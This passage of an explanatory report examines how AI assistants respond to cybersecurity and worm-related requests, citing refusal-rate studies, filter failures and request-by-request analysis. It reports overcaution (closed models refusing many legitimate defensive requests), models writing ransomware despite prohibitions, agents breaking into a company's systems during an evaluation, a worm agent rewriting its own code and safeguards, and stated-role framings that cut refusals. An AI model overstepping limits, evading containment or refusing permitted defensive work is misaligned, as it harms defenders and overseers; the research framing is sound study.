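The problem persists in newer models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in autumn 2026 on 430 known software flaws. For each flaw, a model got three separate tasks: find and explain the flaw, write a demonstration that triggers it, and write a working attack. Three security experts rated each demonstration on a four-point scale by how much more work an attacker would need to do to make it usable. Saebo and colleagues counted requests for explanations and for the less dangerous demonstrations as safe and the rest as risky, which made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

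Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28 and 62 percent of the safe ones. This was partly because all five refused every demonstration, including 157 that the experts had rated in the lower half of the scale. Explanations matter more to a malware analyst, and the models differed widely in how often they refused those. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, while the published rates imply that GPT-5.6 Sol refused about a quarter of them and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly half.

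The refusal figure for Opus 5.5 probably overstates how much help users lose, because Saebo and colleagues counted a request as refused when Anthropic's filter passed it to an older model. In ordinary use, the older model might have answered.

Opus 4.8 refused 93 percent of the less dangerous demonstrations but only 76 percent of the more dangerous ones. Together, the three open-weight models refused 15 of 3,870 requests, and they completed about 60 percent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

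The experts' ratings are also a matter of judgement. Two experts rating the same demonstration disagreed about whether it was safe or risky about 18 percent of the time. A filter therefore can't match every expert's rating, but that doesn't justify refusing every demonstration or half the explanations.

Almost all of the closed models' refusals, 5,586 out of 5,614, came from the developers' filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The filters help to explain why security workers can still meet many refusals. OpenAI tested the model without them, on many subjects besides security, but security workers use the model with the filters on. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, Astra itself declined 2 requests, and OpenAI's filters blocked 863 before they reached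 the model.

OpenAI's own tests of defensive work show a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a proof of concept (a demonstration that a flaw is real) with ordinary access, and 92 percent with the looser safeguards of Daybreak Blue. For red-team exercises, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. The model was able to do the work, so nearly all of the difference comes from the safeguards. Most approved defenders were still waiting for Daybreak Blue in November.

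Some filters also act late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) before a refusal, while nearly all of Astra's refusals were immediate. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, a working result was already in the workspace when the filter stopped the job. A late block wastes an honest user's time and may not prevent any harm.

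Saebo and colleagues also repeated part of the test with an introduction in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester or a researcher testing AI models. Three of the five models they tried hardly changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the safe requests, between 37 and 51 percent depending on the introduction, compared with 53 percent without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, with its refusals falling from 55 percent to as little as 21 percent. Campbell and colleagues' finding about authorisation therefore still holds for at least one current model, while another has the opposite fault. Neither change makes much sense, because a stated purpose proves so little.

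### Blocks that users have reported

Users' accounts show what it is like to be blocked in the middle of a job, but they can't be used to estimate how often blocks happen, because few people write about getting a normal answer.

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a post by a security worker, describes a refusal from April. The writer had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's policy and offered a link to the verification programme. A few days later, Anthropic approved the writer for dual-use work. The approval still excluded things like ransomware, but the model wrote some when the writer asked for it.

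If that account is accurate, the same safeguards failed in both ways for the same person within about a week. The post doesn't establish whether the ransomware worked, and the safeguards had only just been introduced. But the ransomware matters more than the block, because verification isn't supposed to lift a prohibition.

The blocked Shai-Hulud analyst went through verification and got an explanation of the sample the same afternoon. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, didn't have that option in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during an evaluation. Saebo and colleagues recount that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

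This was a large technical company with its own hardware and staff who knew how to set up a model quickly. A hospital or a town council would have found the switch much harder. Defenders can go elsewhere when a model refuses, but in an emergency they may lose hours doing so, which weakens the argument that refusals do them little harm. A company that has been through this once also has a good reason to stop relying on closed models for security work altogether.

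### Harmful requests that get answered

Models also made the opposite mistake in early tests. *RMCBench* (2024) put 473 requests for malicious code to 11 models, which refused only 28.7 percent of them. Among plain requests that described malware in words, the models refused 61 percent of those that used a term such as "virus" or "worm" and 28 percent of those that didn't. Together with Campbell and colleagues' results, this suggests that models of that period relied far too much on a request's wording. They refused defenders who used the normal terms for their work and helped people who asked for the same harmful program in other words.

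Those 11 models are long obsolete, and their scores are hard to compare with later ones. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 sets of test prompts for malicious code, ranging from 100 prompts to 12,662. Some sets use blunt requests and others disguised ones, and the task may be to write a program or to finish one. A model that refuses 80 percent of the prompts in each of two sets therefore hasn't necessarily done equally well on both. No set reports how closely independent raters agreed about which responses were refusals. Campbell and colleagues' experience suggests that this matters, since their automatic and human labels differed for a fifth of the responses they checked.

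Young and Moody also mention an unpublished test of their own that bears on how an assistant should treat questions about worms. They gave 13 coding models pairs of matching prompts, one asking for information about a harmful subject and the other for a harmful program. The models refused nearly all the requests for information but were more willing to write the programs, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The requests for information included how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works and how ransomware spreads. Students often ask such questions, and textbooks answer them. If the result holds up, those models were stricter with the requests they had more reason to answer.

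Newer models are better at resisting attempts to trick them. OpenAI tested its models, without their filters, on prompts designed to get help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. The small GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5 percent, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. A developer that published only refusal rates on harmful prompts could therefore make a model look safer by making it less helpful.

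Criminals do get help from AI assistants. Anthropic has banned many accounts that had used Claude to develop malware. In August 2025 it described a British ransomware seller who seemed unable to write the harder parts without Claude. That November, Google's threat intelligence team reported malware that sent requests to an AI model while running, so attackers used the model during the attack as well as to write the program.

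These reports show that safeguards can fail, but not how often. They cover only the people the companies caught, and they don't count other attackers who gave up after a refusal. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether AI was used in a particular attack. After attackers broke into the software company Vercel in April 2026, its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had sped them up, because they moved fast and understood Vercel's systems well, though a skilled team without AI might have done the same.

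### What has been measured for worms

Palisade Research has come closest to measuring how models respond to a request for self-propagation. Its experiments mainly tested whether AI agents could self-replicate, but it also recorded how often they refused.

| Model | Release | Runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 (14%) |
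| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 (6%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 (56%) |

OpenAI's models became more cautious with each release in the table, while Anthropic's changed little. An open-weight model had the highest refusal rate, so open-weight models can evidently learn to refuse such requests. It was the largest of the four Qwen models that Palisade tested, and it refused in 77 of 124 runs, or 62 percent. The other three refused in between 0 and 19 percent of runs.

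It is unclear how many of the other runs were mistakes. Palisade owned the machines, and some of its prompts presented the task as a security test or a competition, so the agents were doing authorised work. But the agents could not check this, and Anthropic's July categories prohibit self-spreading mechanisms whatever the user says. The closed models in the table have also been superseded. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, five current closed models refused every request for a working attack. They would probably refuse this request too, although those tests used a different task.

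Some sets of malicious prompts include worms. In *RMCBench*, worms are one of 11 categories, and their refusal rate fell between the lowest, 14 percent for phishing, and the highest, for exploiting software flaws. *MOCHA* (2025) also covers worms and viruses, and the models tested on it did particularly badly on rarer types of malware. Hardly any of the prompts resemble the worms of 2026. Young and Moody found that only 2 of the 13 sets cover attacks through software suppliers, which is how Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop spread.

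A little evidence comes from real outbreaks and samples. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks judged, with moderate confidence, that the comments and emojis in a script used in the first Shai-Hulud wave showed that an AI model had written it. They couldn't tell which model or whether any other model had refused first. Google's 2025 report described an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX, which queried Gemini and tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. Google found no sign that the program could break into a network in its current form.

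The only evidence specific to worms that assistants refuse legitimate requests is one anecdote, about the blocked Shai-Hulud analyst. None of these studies measured how often assistants refuse legitimate questions about self-propagating code, whether from an incident responder, a teacher or someone working on artificial life. The rate can only be estimated from related work. Models from 2024 refused about a quarter to a third of malware-analysis requests, and current closed models refuse between 1 percent and nearly half of requests to find and explain a software flaw. The rate for worms might be higher than either, because developers single out worms for special caution in their rules, or lower, because so many questions about worms are historical.

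A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could take a few dozen old worms whose code is already public and ask each assistant to explain each worm, annotate its code, write a detection rule for it, and make it spread again. They could also request a quine and an outbreak simulation to find out whether the vocabulary alone causes refusals. People should read the responses, and the results should list the model's refusals separately from the filter's because they need different fixes.

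## What a good answer contains, request by request

Most people who ask about self-propagating code can get what they need without anyone writing a new worm. The nine requests below run roughly from easy to hard, and an assistant can answer the first four almost in full. The other five are for things that could help a worm spread, so the assistant has to distinguish what the person is trying to do from what they asked for.

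### A quine or an artificial-life experiment

A student who asks for a program that prints its own source code should get one, with an explanation of how it uses the same piece of text twice. The assistant doesn't need to leave anything out, because nothing runs the printed copy.

Artificial-life requests can sound much worse. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors compete for control of a simulated computer, using strategies with names like bombing, scanning and replication. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a short manual for Redcode, the game's programming language, and asked it to write new warriors or improve old ones. Warriors evolved to beat a single opponent could together beat or match 283 of 294 programs by human players, but each one alone beat only about 28 percent of them. When each new warrior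 had to beat all the previous winners, the warriors gradually got better against a wide range of opponents.

An assistant should help with this whole experiment. The request describes self-copying programs that get steadily better at destroying their rivals, but they are written in Redcode, which runs only in the simulator. Kumar and colleagues also suggest applying their method to real exploits and defences. A request to replace the simulated computer with real machines on a network would be very different, even if little of the code changed.

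Developers have no obvious reason to disagree about requests involving quines and Core War. Their policies differ mainly in how many of these requests their filters block by mistake.

### A lecture on a historical worm

A lecturer preparing a class on the Morris worm needs the timeline, an outline of how the worm moved between machines, the mistake that made it so disruptive, and how people stopped it. The mistake belongs in the answer, even though a worm's author could learn from it, because without it students can't understand why the machines crashed. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes any discussion of security practices that schools teach or that appear in textbooks or on Wikipedia. An assistant can also write exercises, such as working out how many machines defenders would have had to protect in advance.

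A working copy of the worm, or a version updated for modern computers, would add considerable risk but barely improve the lecture.

Policies could reasonably differ on recent worms. Irregular suggests that questions about current events may need different handling from questions about older ones, because an assistant's help can matter more during a crisis. A cautious developer might therefore limit a lecture on ChainDrop to what official alerts and news reports contain. The lecture could still cover the stolen keys and the difficulty of the clean-up. The same limit would be wrong for the people doing the clean-up, who need the details immediately.

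### A simulation of spread on an abstract network

Someone studying outbreaks needs a program that represents machines as points on a network and infections as changes in their state. A good answer includes a way to check that program. With the infection and clean-up rates from the earlier worked example, a simulation in which every machine can reach every other should settle with about two thirds of them infected. If the result is very different, the code probably has a bug. The user can then switch to an uneven network and compare protecting random machines with protecting the best-connected ones.

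Ready-made simulators can save much of this work. *Towards Generating Benchmark Datasets for Worm Infection Studies* (2020) used one called ReaSE to produce records of simulated outbreaks. ReaSE generates networks in which a few points have far more connections than the rest, adds ordinary traffic, and can simulate several attacks, including worms. Two kinds of worm were reportedly built for it, but one is not publicly available. An assistant could help a researcher write a replacement, because a simulated worm only passes messages between simulated machines.

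Researchers who need to study real software can use a closed test network. *A Secure Contained Testbed for Analyzing IoT Botnets* (2019) describes several, including V-Network, which uses virtual machines and lets researchers study how worms spread and how well countermeasures work. One team emulated a 3,000-machine version of the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and tested a defence against it.

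The risk grows if the user adds a map of a real network and asks where an infection would do the most damage. A company's administrator needs the answer to decide what to protect first, but an intruder could use it too. Under a permissive policy, the assistant would answer anyone who has the map. Under a stricter one, it might answer only verified accounts, since outsiders rarely have a detailed map of a company's network. Neither policy needs to restrict simulations on invented networks.

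### Explaining a captured sample and cleaning up

An analyst with a captured worm needs to know what it does, which machines it has reached and how to remove it. A good answer explains the worm's behaviour in order, cites the part of the sample that supports each claim, and marks where the code is unclear. It lists the traces to look for, the passwords and keys to replace, and the order in which to do the work, so that a cleaned machine isn't immediately reinfected.

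The analyst also needs a detection rule and a way to test it. *Binary-30K* (2025) describes a collection of 29,793 files for this kind of research, of which 8,023 are malicious. About 37 percent of the malicious files have highly random contents, often a sign of compression or encryption, compared with 1.4 percent of the harmless ones. If a rule flagged every file with highly random contents, about nine in ten of its flags in this collection would be correct. But if a company had 100,000 files and only 100 were malicious, the same rule would catch about 37 of the 100 and raise nearly 1,400 false alarms. An assistant should therefore base the rule on traits specific to the worm, then help the analyst test it on the kind of files the company has.

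An assistant should mention the collection's gaps. All 568 of its Mac files are malicious, so a rule that flagged every Mac program would make no mistakes on them. The collection is also a poor test of a rule for detecting Shai-Hulud, because that rule needs testing on ordinary JavaScript packages.

Help that would make the sample work better, such as corrected code or a version for another system, is riskier, and the analyst doesn't need it for any of the work above. Developers disagree more about who should get this answer without verification than about what it should contain.

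### A live worm for a class

A teacher who asks for a live worm usually wants students to see an infection and learn to deal with it. The argument for providing one is that practice is valuable. Peterson and Reiher, in *Security Exercises for the Online Classroom with DETER*, considered hands-on work essential in the online security course they designed at UCLA, because simple theory is hard to apply to flawed real systems. They also admitted that an exercise using prerecorded alerts felt like interactive pencil-and-paper work. A live worm would be more engaging, but it might behave in ways that neither the students nor the teacher expected.

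But the UCLA course also shows how much students can do without writing a worm, which none of its exercises requires. In one exercise, students play investigators who examine a copy of a client's server disk to find out whether the server has a worm. To make the disk copies realistic, the instructors carried out the attacks in each scenario on a real computer, so the logs were genuine, and then changed details such as names and addresses. In another exercise, students attack deliberately flawed programs, repair them and write a short report. The work takes place on DETER, a shared test network of about 300 machines behind strict firewalls.

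Another model is *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020), which sets out a six-module university course, mostly laboratory work, on collecting, detecting and classifying malware. Teachers who want real samples can use the *Binary-30K* collection, which draws on existing archives and includes worms. Students can study the files without running them, and for many machine-learning assignments they can use a preprocessed version instead of downloading the originals. Only 365 of the malicious files come from an archive that offers disarmed samples, so a teacher should treat the rest as dangerous.

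*Binary-30K* has a safety guide for teachers, and an assistant can help apply it to a particular school. The guide recommends virtual machines or managed laboratory computers, with an isolated or tightly controlled network for anyone handling the original files. It also recommends that teachers set rules on acceptable use, consult the school's IT security and risk offices, and check whether they need formal approval. Students should know in advance whom to call if a sample runs by accident, and that they should disconnect the machine while preserving its logs.

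A laboratory's isolation can also change during a course. *Evaluating virtual laboratory platforms for supporting on-line information security courses* (2022) reports that Zayed University taught ethical hacking on machines cut off from both the campus network and the Internet. When the Covid-19 lockdown began, the university gave students virtual machines to run on their own computers. A live worm acceptable in the original laboratory could have been dangerous on a student's laptop.

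An assistant asked to write a worm for a class should decline and offer to help build the lesson without it. If the lesson is about how antivirus software reacts, the harmless EICAR test file is enough. A developer could reasonably allow the assistant to help a verified university run an old worm in an isolated laboratory. Writing a new one is much harder to justify, since students can learn nearly all the same things from the old one.

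### A self-spreading tool for a red team

A red team might want to find out how far a worm could spread through a client's network. The client is paying to measure that spread, so ordinary administrative software can't replace self-propagating code.

An existing tool can often do what a tester needs. Akamai's *Infection Monkey* is free and shows where malware could move within a network and where the owner could strengthen its defences. Akamai's *Guardicore Infection Monkey documentation hub* describes its agent as a "safe, worm-like" program that scans and spreads through the local network while working with a central server that the testers use. Hundreds of IT teams use the tool, according to Help Net Security's *Open source tool Infection Monkey allows security pros to test their network*.

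The team might still have a fair reason to want something new. The client's security software may recognise a well-known tool, and the test would then show little about how the software would handle an unfamiliar worm. The owner has also agreed to the test, so the main objection to Welchia doesn't apply here.

The owner's agreement covers only the owner's machines. The code that limits where a new tool spreads could contain a mistake, and company networks often connect to suppliers, home offices and visitors' laptops. Someone could also steal the tool after the job or use it elsewhere.

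The better answer is to help the team use the existing tool well. The assistant can draft an agreement listing the permitted addresses and the people who can stop the test, suggest a trial on a small isolated copy of the network, and turn the results into a plan for separating the most exposed systems. If the client wants to know how its defences respond to something unfamiliar, the testers can check individual steps by hand without joining them into a program that spreads.

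Policies differ even on this. Infection Monkey does adversary emulation, which Anthropic puts in its Red Team tier, so an unverified user may get less help with the tool even though it is free to download. An outside testing firm has to apply in its own name. If it qualifies for the defensive tier, Anthropic gives it that access while considering the rest of the application. It seems reasonable to require verification before helping someone run the tool, but verification doesn't seem a good enough reason to help them remove its limits.

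### Details that a published study withheld

A reader of the Toronto study might ask for the tools or the reasoning structure that the researchers left out. The best reason to help is that a scientist would need those parts to check the result.

But the assistant could only guess at what the Toronto team did, and a scientist needs the original design. Even a wrong guess could give an attacker a design that works, so the answer would help an attacker more than a scientist.

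A good answer says that the omission was deliberate and points the reader to the university's vetting process. It can also explain which conclusions depend on the missing parts and discuss the main reasons attacks failed. The test network and the account of containment that Guan and colleagues promised to publish would be enough for many studies of defences.

Programmers who build ordinary AI agents constantly ask how to give them memory or tools, and an assistant should answer. Developers may reasonably disagree about whether these questions still count as general engineering when they follow a request to recreate the worm. Under a cautious policy, the assistant would treat them as part of that project. Under a more permissive one, it would still give textbook-level answers but wouldn't adapt them to attacking machines. The permissive policy is probably better, since the general advice is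 widely available.

### A broken sample that an analyst wants to run

The analyst has good reasons to want a working copy of the worm, since reading the code may not be enough to show what it does. Compressed or encrypted code can hide its purpose until it runs, and the figures from *Binary-30K* suggest that such code is common in malware. During an outbreak, a successful run could also reveal, hours sooner than a careful reading would, which systems the worm contacts.

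The objection is that a repaired worm can spread, and the assistant cannot take the repair back if the analyst was lying or the worm escapes the laboratory.

Some of the analyst's options avoid this choice. The assistant can first help find out whether the sample or the laboratory is at fault. If it's the sample, the analyst can look for an intact capture of the same worm or a security company's published analysis of its behavior. The assistant can also explain from the code what the failing part would probably have done, and say how confident it is.

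A developer might go further for a verified laboratory and help it run a sample with its spreading routine removed. The analyst would learn a good deal from that, although a dishonest user could put the routine back. Other developers could reasonably refuse any repair, as Anthropic's July rules required. Under either policy, an unverified user should get help with the laboratory and the analysis, but not with the worm itself.

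### A worm meant to patch machines

Someone who proposes a patching worm is trying to solve a real problem, because some machines never get patched. The problem is also getting more urgent. Guan and colleagues warn that an AI-driven worm could exploit a newly published flaw within hours, before most organisations have installed the patch. They propose adapting their prototype to find weaknesses and patch them. If one company owns all the machines, it can consent, and the usual objection about breaking into strangers' computers doesn't apply.

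But finding and patching weaknesses doesn't require a program that copies itself. An ordinary management system can do both from a central server, with a list of the machines, a record of failures and a way to stop. A worm's main advantage is that it also reaches machines missing from the list. Their owners may not have agreed to the patch, or nobody may have tested it with their software. Welchia, a 2003 worm that installed a Windows patch without asking owners, disrupted networks with the traffic it generated.

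A good answer starts with finding the missing machines. The assistant can help scan the company's own network, compare the results with the company's records, and plan a rollout that begins with a small test group. It can suggest isolating machines that can't be patched from the rest of the network. Anthropic lists patch management and deployment as benign, so none of this should need verification.

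A company's computers may pass an update to neighbouring computers to reduce network traffic. This is a borderline case, much like the self-copying antivirus updates that Bontchev accepted. A strict classifier might treat it as self-spreading, but a sensible policy would allow it.

### Declining part of a request

OpenAI illustrated its access levels with a request to demonstrate an attack and gave two replies that an unverified user might get. One reads "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" and suggests rephrasing the request or joining the verification programme. The other states what the model won't provide, then offers safer help, including searches for suspicious log entries and a document explaining the flaw and its fix.

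The second reply is much better. The user knows exactly what is missing and has something to work with, and the reply doesn't imply that they are a criminal. However, it doesn't mention verified access, which could have got the user the demonstration. Advice to rephrase is more doubtful, because it encourages honest people to describe their work less accurately and dishonest people to keep trying.

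An assistant could tell the teacher, "I won't write a new worm, because a copy could escape. Here is a lab in which students find an infection on a disk image and trace how it got there." The lab should follow in the same reply, because a partial refusal feels like a complete one if the teacher has to ask again for the useful part.

An assistant should mention verified access only when it might help. It could make a real difference to a malware analyst whose work a classifier keeps blocking. Suggesting it to someone who wants a new worm would waste their time if the programme doesn't allow one. Someone who asks for a quine shouldn't have to prove their identity to get it.

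Questions can also help if the answers would change what the assistant does. For example, asking whether a sample crashes on every machine or only in the analyst's laboratory helps the analyst find the fault. Asking whether the analyst is authorised sounds more responsible but is less useful, because anyone can say yes.

The assistant also has to be honest about what it leaves out. It should not try to make an answer safer by secretly putting a mistake in the code or writing a detection rule that misses part of the worm. A defender could rely on that rule during an outbreak, and after discovering one such trick would have little reason to trust the assistant's other answers.

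An assistant should judge a request mainly by what the answer would create and where that could run. A paragraph about a worm can't run anywhere. A warrior, which is a program written for the game Core War, can run only in its simulator, while a repaired worm can run on any machine with the right weakness. Alarming words are a less useful guide, and no single one should decide the matter. "Bombing" is a normal strategy in Core War, "payload" appears in ordinary incident reports, and a harmful request can avoid all such words.

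Irregular lists five possible responses for developers: allow, allow and monitor, allow after verification, refuse and monitor, and refuse. A developer could allow the simulation, monitor accounts that analyse captured worms, and require verification for help with Infection Monkey. It could refuse to repair the broken sample but watch for repeated attempts, since a single request proves little. Linder and colleagues note that a partial answer can reduce the risk and still be of some use to the user.

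### When the assistant can run code

A person who receives an explanation still has to act on it, but an agent that runs a command can change a machine before anyone has read the explanation. Linder and colleagues point out that an organisation might allow an assistant to give guidance or write code but forbid it to carry out the same task, and they suggest adding this distinction to their framework.

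The difference between reading code and running it matters most for the captured sample. An agent can write a detection rule just by reading the file. But an agent that tries to be thorough might run the worm to confirm a theory, or install an infected package to see what is inside, which can be enough to start the worm. The agent may also have access to a developer's keys, which Shai-Hulud steals. It should work on a copy of the sample in an environment with no real keys, and treat permission to analyse the file as permission only to read it.

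Agents also have to respect limits on where they act. In OpenAI's example of an attack on a live system, the program that GPT-5.5-Cyber writes first builds a list of targets from the single address the user gave. The published output shows it succeeding only against a local test server, so the example doesn't show how far the list would have extended. An agent working for a red team should take its targets from the owner's written list and stop to ask before adding any.

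If an agent runs self-propagating code, somebody has to check that the code can't escape. The Toronto experiment shows why the agent can't do this itself. The worm's agent changed its own code several times after an attack or copying attempt failed. Guan and colleagues therefore assumed it could alter any safeguard on the machines it controlled, and put the safeguards where it couldn't reach them.

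The experiment had four layers of protection. The virtual machines' host blocked all outgoing traffic except what it specifically allowed. A separate service supplied stored copies of software, so the machines appeared to have Internet access. The laboratory's servers also blocked outside connections, in case something got past the first block. A cryptographic check prevented the agent from starting by accident outside the laboratory. Automatic monitors watched these protections continuously and restored any that failed.

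The imitation Internet access in that laboratory also shows why an agent can't judge its surroundings from the inside. A successful download would suggest that the machine was online when it wasn't. In another laboratory, a failed connection might mean only that one website was down, while a worm could still reach computers in the office next door. An agent can run such tests and should stop if it finds a connection to the outside, but finding none doesn't prove that the laboratory is closed.

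A user's statement that "this is a sandbox" is even weaker evidence, because an honest user may be mistaken. Zayed University's students could have described their virtual machines as isolated, but those machines used network address translation. This usually stops outsiders from starting a connection to a virtual machine, but by default it lets the machine connect outwards, which a worm needs to do to spread.

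Guan and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers examine the containment plan separately from the research, with minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the experiment down. An assistant can help write the plan and suggest ways to test it, but it shouldn't approve the plan. Until someone outside the experiment has approved it, an agent should read the worm's code without running it.
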